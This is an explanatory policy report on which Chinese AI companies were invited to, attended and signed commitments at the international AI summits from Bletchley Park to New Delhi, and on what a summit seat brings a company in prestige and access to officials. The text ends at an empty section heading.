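# Summit invitations and international standing for Chinese AI companies

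## The AI summits and the forms a company's participation takes

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments discuss artificial intelligence with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. France hosted the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates is to host in 2028.

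A few Chinese AI companies have attended the AI summits, and a few have signed safety commitments there. Here, a "seat" means any formal place a company holds at such a forum, from an exhibition stand to a closed meeting with ministers. A company may hope that a seat will bring it standing, meaning that governments and international bodies come to treat it as a leading developer whose views count.

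The summit series has no treaty or charter. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from shortly before the Paris summit, found that the host had typically decided who came and what the meeting was about, and that the main theme had followed the host's national priorities. A July 2026 update (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) still found informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the series has no coordinating body and that nobody formally tracks promises from one summit to the next.

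Hosts sometimes choose to share the work. France drew on a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions for the Paris summit, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), but no rule required it to. A host can therefore invite a Chinese company, leave it out or attach a condition to its invitation without any other government's formal consent. The weakness is that the next host can do the opposite.

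### The Chinese companies

Eight developers come up repeatedly. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group from Hangzhou, develops the Qwen models. Tencent, the Shenzhen company behind the messaging app WeChat, develops the Hunyuan models. Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and develops the Ernie models. Zhipu AI, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and now uses the name Z.ai, develops the GLM models. MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that makes language and video models. 01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee in 2023, named its early models Yi. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and drew worldwide attention with its R1 model in January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit. Moonshot, another Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models.

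Only three of the eight companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the main company pledge to come out of the summits. Zhipu AI was an original signatory, and MLex (2025) reported that the UK government added MiniMax and 01.AI to the list on 7 February 2025.

### Declarations, commitments and attendance

The statement that "China signed" at a summit can mean quite different things, because governments and companies sign separate documents, and many attendees sign nothing.

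The declarations from the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi summits are statements by governments and do not bind companies. At Bletchley, 28 governments signed the declaration, according to a minister's statement to the UK Parliament, and China was among them. Seoul produced two declarations. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed to the first, and the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces its text. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the second a day later. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese officials and companies took part in Seoul in person, but it does not list China as a signatory. In New Delhi, more than 90 countries signed the declaration, including both China and the United States according to Hickok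 and colleagues.

A commitment here is a pledge that companies make in their own name. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Zhipu AI among the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from the first day of the Seoul summit. Zhipu is a Chinese company, but China did not sign that summit's ministerial statement. At the New Delhi summit, China joined the declaration, but The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names no Chinese companies among those that joined the summit's voluntary pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

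The two company pledges also differ considerably in what they commit companies to do. In New Delhi, companies promised to share anonymised insights into how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and local contexts. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), called this a retreat from the Seoul pledge, which addressed severe risks. A company that signed a pledge at an AI summit may therefore have promised little about safety, depending on the summit.

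Attending a summit does not commit a company to anything. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Alibaba and Tencent among the confirmed attendees, but the list gives only the names of organisations. It does not show whom the two companies sent, which sessions those people attended or whether they spoke.

### Kinds of seat

Velasco and colleagues distinguish levels of involvement for countries, from attending and observing, through contributing to discussions, to negotiating and endorsing the final text. The same ordering works reasonably well for companies, with exhibitors added at the bottom. This ordering is a judgement about value; no host has published an official ranking.

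An exhibition stand is the easiest form of participation to get. For the expo beside the New Delhi summit, companies filled in a form, the organisers reviewed it, and successful applicants received their booth details and costs, according to The Samikhsya's *India AI Impact Expo 2026*, published before the event. The organisers planned for more than 400 exhibitors in ten halls. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, welcomed foreign exhibitors and offered them and the expo's partners a place in a themed pavilion, business meetings and five days of visibility. Any large trade fair sells roughly the same things, and sponsorship that buys only visibility belongs at the same level. The Paris summit was more selective. According to The News International's *World and tech leaders grapple with AI challenges at Paris summit*, selected companies, academics and non-profit groups showed their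 work in the same hall where political leaders were meeting.

The value of attendance alone depends on how many others attend. The UK government (2023) counted about 150 representatives, including heads of government, at Bletchley over two days. Paris had around 1,500 guests on its first day. New Delhi was open to the general public, so a badge there was not a mark of selection as an invitation to Bletchley had been.

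Speaking slots vary just as widely. New Delhi had panels that any registered visitor could watch, and Paris had more than 100 side events on the summit's second day, including a business day at the start-up campus Station F. The other speakers also matter. PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* (2026) lists industry leaders as speakers at the New Delhi opening ceremony, alongside the Indian prime minister, the French president and the UN secretary-general. A company that spoke on a panel, at a side event or at the opening ceremony can truthfully advertise that it has "spoken at the summit".

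The summits' closed sessions have shorter guest lists. On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten companies to discuss testing new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names all ten companies, from Amazon Web Services to xAI. None is Chinese, although Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit's attendance list. On the second day in Seoul, ministers met people the UK government called key figures from industry.

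New Delhi also had a meeting of this kind, but with a different purpose. IANS's *PM Modi clocks hectic, action-packed day at India AI Impact Summit* reported that Prime Minister Narendra Modi met more than 50 business leaders behind closed doors. The official programme covered investment, research collaboration, supply chains and the deployment of AI. In Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026), an apparently automated summary of a round table between Modi and chief executives that day, Google talks about a $15 billion AI hub and FedEx about a logistics centre. Its speaker list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. Such a session offers real access to a head of government, but the discussion is about what the company will bring to the host country. It would be more natural to attach a safety condition to a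 session like Bletchley's.

The most valuable form of participation is helping to draft a summit's texts, because it lets a company shape the rules that others will then judge it by. There is little evidence of which companies have done so. South Korea's science minister said in May 2024 that companies had established the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in collaboration with the Korean and UK governments, but did not say which companies wrote what, so Zhipu AI's signature is not evidence that it helped write them. Before the Paris summit, more than 800 people from public bodies, companies, research and non-governmental organisations took part in contact groups. They helped prepare the summit, but that falls some way short of drafting. Even Velasco and colleagues, who want leading AI companies in a permanent core group on advanced AI, suggest observer status for them if only countries can be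 members.

### What the Frontier AI Safety Commitments require

The Seoul text is the most demanding document companies have signed at the summits, and it is the obvious candidate for any condition a host might set for attending. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy held in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes".

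The first outcome, which contains most of the substance, is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. A company must assess risk across a model's whole life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, and explain how it chose them. It must also explain how it will keep a model's risks below those thresholds, such as by changing the model's behaviour or guarding its weights (the numerical values that training produces) against theft.

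The text lets companies choose which risks count as severe. The governments' statement the next day gave two examples: a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can evade human oversight. If testing shows that a model has reached a threshold, the company applies its safeguards and may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can reduce the risk that far, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

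The second outcome is accountability within the company, which must assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work. The third is transparency to outsiders. Companies must publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They must also explain what part, if any, governments, academics and civil society play in checking them.

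Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which gave the first 16 companies almost nine months. The text sets no separate date for companies that signed later, so on a literal reading MiniMax and 01.AI had three days.

The commitments leave a company a lot of room. The company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, although the text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a breach has occurred. It may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer some months behind the leaders could argue that none of its models qualifies.

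Where the text mentions input on thresholds, outside evaluation or the sharing of details too sensitive to publish, it singles out the company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where it is headquartered. For Chinese signatories such as Zhipu AI, that is the Chinese government. A summit host has no right to see more than the company publishes, unless the company chooses to treat it as one of the "trusted actors" that the text also mentions.

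The commitments are voluntary, and the text provides for no penalties, no inspector and no procedure for removing a company from the list. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed them in the UK government's announcement but said that regulation would have to accompany them. Some signatories have missed the deadline for publishing a framework. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker by a non-profit that studies the risks of frontier models, still listed Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories that had not published one, along with Mistral and others from outside China.

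## Which Chinese companies were invited, came and signed, from Bletchley to New Delhi

### Bletchley Park: whether to invite China

The public argument before the first summit focused far more on the Chinese government than on Chinese companies. Former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak asking him to reconsider China's invitation. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reports that she wanted the UK to work with allies and not with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy required at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

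The invitation was in tension with UK policy. Chatham House pointed out that the government had called China an "epoch-defining" challenge and had kept the Chinese telecoms company Huawei out of its 5G network. But the UK also wanted to lead on AI governance, and China had advanced AI and detailed rules for it. Several leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies were expected to miss the summit, so China's attendance mattered more to the UK.

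Some months earlier, participants at a workshop held by the research organisation GovAI disagreed about whether to include China. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, reports that several of them thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into useful talks. The G7 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, would exclude China by default, and the UN might struggle to make progress. These participants also expected China to accept rules more readily if it had helped to write them. One participant objected that China's presence might make other governments less keen to come, and that it would cause more disagreements and make some subjects hard to discuss freely. Garfinkel and Heim thought side meetings without China would partly solve this, and the UK later did something similar.

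Opinion on China's invitation stayed divided after the summit. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who thought the invitation mattered because China and the United States are the two main developers of frontier models. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expected little cooperation to follow. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China two weeks before the summit, and Drexel described American policy as close to economic war.

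### The companies at Bletchley

Alibaba and Tencent are the only Chinese organisations among the 40 companies and industry bodies on the UK government's list of confirmed attendees, which does not include Baidu. Two other Chinese organisations appear under academia and civil society: the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety.

The UK last updated the list on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, so strictly it shows who had agreed to come. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* is good confirmation that Alibaba and Tencent came, because it names both among the Chinese attendees and Concordia's chief executive was there.

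It is less clear whether they came as part of an official Chinese delegation or as industry guests. Reuters reported before the summit that representatives of the two companies would join Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, along with foreign ministry officials and academics. The British list puts them under industry. If they came with a delegation, their seats depended on Beijing's choice of delegates as well as the host's choice of guests.

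Most of what is publicly known about who was invited and how senior the attendees were comes from an article in The Wire China, written shortly after the summit by Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. By his account, the UK invited Baidu, which stayed away, probably because Chinese officials had not given it clear guidance. Alibaba and Tencent sent regional managers. Triolo thinks the UK probably addressed its invitations to the chief executives of all three companies, and that none of them chose to come. OpenAI sent its chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft sent its president, Brad Smith, and the start-up Inflection sent Mustafa Suleyman.

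Triolo also judged that Huawei, 01.AI and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were "almost certainly not invited". He suggested this might be because of political sensitivity, or because the organisers did not know the second tier of Chinese developers well. He gives no source for any of this, and some of it is openly guesswork. The official list does not settle whether these companies were invited.

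Size may have influenced the selection. Executives at medium-sized listed technology companies complained that invitations went only to those with the largest models, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). The UK cannot have applied such a rule strictly, because its list includes techUK, a trade association. A size rule might explain why the UK did not invite 01.AI, which was months old, but it does not explain the absence of Huawei and ByteDance.

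Companies did not have to publish safety policies to get a place either. According to Triolo, six companies published theirs in the run-up to the summit, all of them American. Alibaba and Tencent had places without doing so.

### The testing agreement and the closing session

The agreement on testing new models, reached on the second day at Bletchley, named ten companies, none of them Chinese. In the UK government's text, the participants agree that governments and developers should work together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, before and after release. Governments would make sure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed in their countries. They would also build up public testing capacity and, where it was safe, share results with other countries where a company planned to release the model. The UK contributed its new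 AI Safety Institute, whose first job was to prepare evaluations in time for the models due the following year.

The document is a statement by the chair, and the companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, so "agreement" is too strong a word. Axios noted that it was unclear which models governments would test, or when.

Triolo wrote that Alibaba and Tencent did not back the agreement, which could mean that they refused it or that nobody offered it to them. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reported that China's science ministry declined to explain why China had not agreed. The agreement gave the main role to the government of the country where a company develops its models. With China outside it, Alibaba and Tencent had no obvious way to take part.

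China's government had a similar experience on the second day. Wu had spoken at the opening session on the first day, when China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, but the original plan appears to have been to leave him out of the second day altogether. In what Triolo calls a "strange compromise", the UK admitted Wu to a ministerial meeting but kept him out of a later session of "like-minded" governments and company leaders, which ended in the group photograph. The UK did not list Wu among the day's participants, but the Chinese ministry told Reuters the next day that he had been there.

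Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had already said on television that some sessions were for like-minded countries, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters mentioned two other possible reasons for China's absence: China had not backed the testing agreement, and Wu was junior to the others in the room. When a journalist asked why China was missing, Sunak did not answer directly. He said that both those who had opposed inviting China and those who had thought it would never agree to anything were wrong.

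So the first host did grade access within its own summit, admitting Chinese guests but excluding them from the closing session, which was the most valuable. The only reason a minister gave in public was political alignment. Nobody suggested that Alibaba or Tencent could have earned a place in that session by making safety commitments.

### Seoul: one signature out of sixteen

At Seoul, a newcomer, Zhipu AI, was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government said that the 16 represented "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". This was a stretch for China, because none of its big technology groups signed, including Alibaba and Tencent. Zhipu ranked third among Chinese companies selling language models to businesses, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI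 Promises* (Singer, 2025).

Singer, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that the people behind the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, once they saw how much the effort depended on China. He did not name the companies or say why they did not sign, but he cautioned that their absence was "not necessarily due to lack of interest". Signing was therefore open to at least some Chinese companies besides Zhipu, but they chose not to sign or could not.

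It is unclear who, if anyone, represented Zhipu in Seoul. South China Morning Post's *China's Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024) reported that the leaders' session on the first day was a video meeting. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, supplied a comment for the UK government's announcement, but this does not show that he attended. He called for robust safety measures that align AI systems with human values, and did not mention risk thresholds or the promised safety framework. Zhipu may well have sent someone, since a British announcement from the second day recorded that Chinese companies attended in person.

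The list of signatories then stayed the same until 7 February 2025, when the UK added MiniMax and 01.AI, along with the American chip company Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic. The update log on the UK government's page for the commitments records only that "additional organisations" had joined. The UK technology ministry did not answer questions from MLex. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended several side events, describes the lack of any announcement as unusual.

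MiniMax and 01.AI may have signed to raise their standing abroad, but they got very little publicity for it. It is unclear whether the companies or the UK wanted so little publicity.

Alibaba and Tencent did not sign, but MLex reported that both had invested in MiniMax, which did, and that the backers of Zhipu, another signatory, included Tencent and companies in the Alibaba group. The commitments cover a signatory's own models, so they did not apply to Alibaba's Qwen or Tencent's Hunyuan.

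### Paris: a vice premier and a handful of companies

Two weeks before Paris, Singer hoped that many more Chinese companies would sign. That hope had some basis, since 17 Chinese companies had signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, a domestic pledge with similar language, in December 2024. All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul text were among the 17, as were Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The other 14 had made no safety promises at a summit, and none of them joined in Paris. The UK government's page shows no additions after 7 February.

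The Chinese state sent a more senior official to Paris than the vice minister it had sent to Bletchley. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing came as President Xi Jinping's special representative. China signed the summit's final statement, but the United States and the UK did not (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

Several Chinese AI companies attended, according to Geopolitechs, but few have been named. Zhipu was there, and EnterpriseAM reported its prediction that AI could reach "consciousness" by 2030. It is unclear whether MiniMax or 01.AI sent anyone. Baidu and the computer maker Lenovo became founding members of a new French-led alliance for sustainable AI, alongside 35 American and European technology companies. Members made a promise about AI's environmental footprint, not about dangerous models, and could join without travelling to Paris.

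The main Chinese announcement on safety came from universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks, which launched the China AI Safety & Development Association at a side event. The association presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's list of founding members includes no commercial developers. Geopolitechs described the association as a loose network without a secretariat.

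DeepSeek drew the most interest of any Chinese company, but reports conflict on whether its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended the Paris summit. A few days before it, the French president's office said there were "talks" on hosting him, according to Fortune (2025). The Macau Daily Times reported that he had an invitation but might not come. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Attends AI Summit in Paris* (2025) mentions only an invitation, despite its headline. EnterpriseAM's report on the summit itself noted his absence. Most likely, France invited Liang and he did not attend, for reasons that have not been made public.

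### New Delhi: an invitation during the Chinese New Year

India invited China well in advance. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, confirmed the invitation at a press briefing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* (2025). The Asia Society Policy Institute expected a Chinese delegation and saw this as a sign of warmer relations. Closer to the summit, StratNews Global's *New Delhi Rolls Out Red Carpet for Largest Global Meet on AI* still described China's participation as unconfirmed.

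TIME described China as "all but absent" from the New Delhi summit, and DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) contrasted its limited presence with the more visible American and allied delegations. Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* went further and said that China had sent no delegation. The expo had 13 pavilions for countries and regions, including Russia, Japan and Tajikistan, according to Press Information Bureau's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026), but none for China. A Chinese-made robot dog became a star attraction at the expo, but its display on another exhibitor's stand does not mean that its manufacturer took part in the summit.

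Shaastra attributed China's absence to the Chinese New Year, which fell in the week of the summit. This is plausible, since much of China stops work for the holiday. It is also convenient for both governments, because it avoids mentioning their strategic rivalry. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains, The Asia Group reported. Nothing on record shows whether the holiday, politics or both kept China away. The Geneva summit is in June, well clear of the holiday, so a Chinese absence there would point more strongly to politics.

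China endorsed the summit's declaration even though it did not send much of a delegation. The Asia Group counted 89 countries and international organisations that endorsed it, and Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, counted 88. Later counts are slightly higher.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, announced on 19 February, were the companies' counterpart to the declaration. The Asia Group names seven North American signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian ones (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). It lists no Chinese company, but it introduces the names with "including", so the list may be incomplete.

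The two promises cover usage data and multilingual testing, but not severe risks. The companies are to publish their usage findings by the next summit and report progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, however, called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. The absence of Chinese signatures is weak evidence about Chinese companies' attitude to safety, because signing did not require the kind of promise that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had already made.

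### Reading the lists

An attendance list is good evidence that a host was willing to have a company there and that the company was willing to come. It can also show change over time. Alibaba and Tencent were the Chinese companies at the first summit, and all the later Chinese signatures on the safety commitments came from smaller start-ups.

A missing name is much harder to interpret, because the host may not have invited the company or the company may have declined. Only a refusal is evidence of how much companies want to attend. The hosts' published documents from the four summits record acceptances and signatures. The known or probable refusals are few: Baidu at Bletchley, some unnamed companies before Seoul, and Liang Wenfeng in Paris. Journalists and analysts are the source for all three, and none of the companies has given a reason in these accounts. A company might refuse because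 it has no clearance from Beijing, dislikes the text, resents American export controls or thinks the trip is not worth its chief executive's time. A host planning to attach conditions to an invitation would want to know the reason, since a company that sees little value in attending will not publish a safety framework to get in.

A host could partly fix this by publishing its invitations, the replies and each delegate's rank. No host does so regularly, presumably because it would embarrass some guests.

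The table sets out the record for each company. "Unclear" means that there is no reliable public evidence either way.

| Summit | Company | Invited | Attended | Rank of delegate | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Alibaba, Tencent | Yes | Yes | Regional managers, according to Triolo | Not party to the testing agreement |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Baidu | Yes, according to Triolo | No | None | No |
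| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Huawei, ByteDance, 01.AI | Probably not, according to Triolo | Not on the official list | None | No |
| Seoul, 2024 | Zhipu AI | Yes, at least to sign | Unclear | Unclear; chief executive quoted in the announcement | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 |
| Seoul, 2024 | Other Chinese companies, unnamed | Approached to sign, according to Singer | Unclear | Unclear | No |
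| Paris, 2025 | Zhipu AI | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Nothing new |
| Paris, 2025 | MiniMax, 01.AI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 7 February 2025 |
| Paris, 2025 | Baidu, Lenovo | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Sustainable AI alliance only |
| Paris, 2025 | DeepSeek | Yes, its founder | Founder probably absent | None known | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Any Chinese developer | Government invited; companies unclear | None named in reports | None known | None on the reported list |

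## What a seat gives a company: prestige, access to officials and influence on the agenda

A company might want a seat for prestige, access to foreign officials, or influence on what governments discuss and agree on. The few known or probable refusals suggest that some companies can do without all three.

### Prestige

A company gains prestige when people who matter to its business see governments treating it as a leading developer. For a Chinese AI company, these people are foreign customers, investors, possible recruits and officials at home, and a seat is unlikely to impress them all equally. A ministry or hospital abroad that is choosing an AI supplier may be unable to test the models' safety itself, and might take a place on a British government list as a sign that the supplier is respectable. Investors will usually look at sales and costs first.

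Zhipu AI probably gained the most prestige from the summits. It signed in May 2024, joining Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on the list, and the South China Morning Post's headline named it alongside two of them. A start-up would struggle to buy that association. MiniMax and 01.AI, which the UK added to the list without an announcement, gained far less from signing the same text. The prestige seems to come more from the publicity around a signature than from the promise itself, and the host controls much of that publicity.

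Zhipu seems to want a reputation for safety abroad. *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*, from the small technology news site The Biggish, reported that the company was positioning itself around international AI safety standards. It was also turning to Southeast Asia and the Middle East, where it offers its models on ready-made servers called "AI-in-a-Box". A safety pledge could plausibly help it attract buyers there, but this reporting doesn't show that any customer chose Zhipu because of one.

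Investors are easier to study because Zhipu and MiniMax have both listed in Hong Kong. Zhipu's shares began trading on 8 January 2026. Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* reported that the sale raised more than HK$4.3 billion (about $552 million) and that the company was worth HK$57.5 billion at the end of the first day. Local investors oversubscribed their portion 1,159.5 times, and international investors theirs 15.3 times. The gap probably has more to do with the small local portion and keen retail investors in Hong Kong share sales than with foreign doubts about Zhipu.

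Little evidence suggests that the Seoul signature drove this demand. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) attributed international investors' interest in Chinese developers to the developers' growing role in open-source AI, model performance and low costs. The city was celebrating a local company, so it had good reason to mention international recognition too if it thought investors cared about it.

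The prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax would be a better test of how much the companies value the Seoul commitments, because a prospectus is written carefully for investors and lawyers check every claim. If either company presented the commitments as a strength of the business, that would be good evidence that it values them. Mentioning them only among the risks would suggest that it sees them as a burden, and leaving them out would suggest that they hardly matter to it. MiniMax has some reason to mention them, since its listing document describes it as "a global AI foundation model company". They could also appear in the sustainability report of about 30 pages in MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A host preparing for Geneva could search all these documents in an afternoon.

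There is even less evidence about whether a summit seat helps a company recruit. Researchers probably choose an employer for its models, computing power and pay, and a seat is unlikely to change many of their decisions.

The effect at home is better documented. On 23 September 2026, Chinese media reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been invited to speak about AI at the UN Security Council that day. The Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻) referred to Chinese and American "AI giants" in its headline, *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026). In *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Zhang (2026) reported that Chinese experts saw the invitations as a sign of Chinese companies' growing role in global discussions. One of them, the economist Liu Gang, thought the invitations might reflect a wider recognition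 that AI governance needs all the major technology players.

The Global Times gave much of the credit to China itself, because the experts also took the invitations as proof of the country's commitment to global AI governance. This could still help a company a lot if it depends on official goodwill. All of this coverage appeared before the meeting began, so both companies got the publicity even though neither seems to have spoken.

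DeepSeek became famous through its R1 model without a summit seat, and the invitations to Paris and the Security Council followed. When a company's models attract this much attention, invitations are more a result of prestige than a source of it. A seat should do more for a company like 01.AI, which few foreign officials would otherwise have heard of. This is a problem for hosts, because the companies with the most to gain from a seat may be some way behind the frontier, where a safety commitment matters less.

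### Access to officials

At a summit, a company's staff can meet ministers and regulators who would not otherwise see them. The staff might learn which rules a government is considering, argue against restrictions on Chinese technology or seek a public contract. This is easier at a small summit, although the regional managers whom Alibaba and Tencent sent to Bletchley were not in the best position to use the opportunity.

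In the summer of 2026 the best access seems to have gone to Western companies. France invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta, Mistral and several start-ups to the G7 summit in Évian in June, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026). G7 leaders discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with technology executives over a working lunch.

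In July, the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president and the head of Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and government, heads of UN agencies and company executives, and it should offer longer-lasting access than a lunch does. Tanner and colleagues name executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Cohere, Google and Qualcomm. They name no Chinese company as a member of the commission or a guest at Évian, though neither list is complete.

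The commission's stated priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Chinese companies have a lot to offer in that work, so their apparent absence is more surprising here than at a summit of the G7, which does not include China. The focus on connectivity also means that an executive can meet regularly with heads of government without discussing the risks of frontier models.

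Most of the evidence of Chinese companies' access at the AI summits shows only that they attended. It is not publicly known, for example, whether Zhipu's presence in Paris led to a meeting or a contract. A meeting listed in a minister's published diary would be better evidence, as would a procurement notice that mentioned a contact made at the summit. Even a contract signed soon afterwards would not by itself show that the summit led to it, because companies tend to attend events in countries where they are already trying to sell.

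### Paying for visibility at AI for Good

Companies can also pay to attend or sponsor events that government officials attend. The AI for Good Global Summit is an ITU event in Geneva, separate from the government-hosted AI summits, and in 2026 it ran from 7 to 10 July. In a presentation of its plans, ITU offered diamond, gold and silver sponsorship, as well as categories for networking and session partners. It charged for passes, with a 25% discount for ITU Sector Members, Associates and Academia members. Delegations from ITU member states got in free, with special passes for leaders and unlimited gold passes for everyone else, so paying companies could expect many officials to be there.

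China had a national pavilion at the 2026 AI for Good Global Summit, as did the United States, Japan, Switzerland, Kazakhstan and Malawi. Xinhua's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 kicks off in Geneva* (2026), from China's state news agency, consists mostly of photographs. They show a dancing robot made by the Chinese company AgiBot and visitors playing with a robot dog from China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator. Each company got both international exposure and coverage at home from a single stand or demonstration.

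The ITU featured Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, as a speaker. It also introduced him as director of Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, and as a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI. He may have been chosen more for those roles than for his connection to Alibaba.

Paid exhibition space elsewhere is a reasonable substitute for a stand at a summit expo, but not for a private meeting where a company can discuss matters such as export controls with a minister. Because companies can buy this visibility, summit hosts cannot easily use the lesser kinds of seat, such as an expo stand, to reward safety commitments. The ITU bases its discounts on the type of organisation paying, not on whether it has made or kept any such commitments. If Switzerland asked a Chinese company to publish a safety framework in return for an exhibition stand in June 2027, the company could decline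 and show its products at AI for Good, in the same city.

### The US restrictions on Zhipu AI

How the United States treated Zhipu is the nearest thing to a test of whether standing protects a company. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, the US government put it on the Entity List over alleged military ties, as The Biggish reported. Exporters need a licence to send American technology to the foreign organisations on this list. The listing limited Zhipu's prospects in Western markets, which helps explain its interest in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

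If signing the Seoul commitments gave Zhipu any protection, it was not enough, even though the United States had taken part in the summit and leading American developers had signed the same document. But the case is an imperfect test of whether signing protects a company, because the American complaint concerned Zhipu's alleged military connections, while the commitments concern severe risks from a company's models. A developer could keep every promise in the Seoul text and still work for an army. The American officials who made the decision may not have considered the signature at all.

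Zhipu also kept its place at the summits after the restrictions. The UK left it on the list of signatories, and the company was in Paris a month later. Its Hong Kong share sale went well less than a year after the restrictions were imposed. Trade policy and summit standing appear to have been almost unrelated, perhaps because different governments, and different departments within them, handle each.

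This matters for a host because relief from American export controls is probably one of the things any Chinese developer most wants, and a British, French or Swiss host cannot offer it. The host can offer a conversation with its own ministers, and perhaps with American officials who attend, but after Zhipu's experience a company would be unwise to expect such conversations to help it much in Washington.

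### Influence on the agenda

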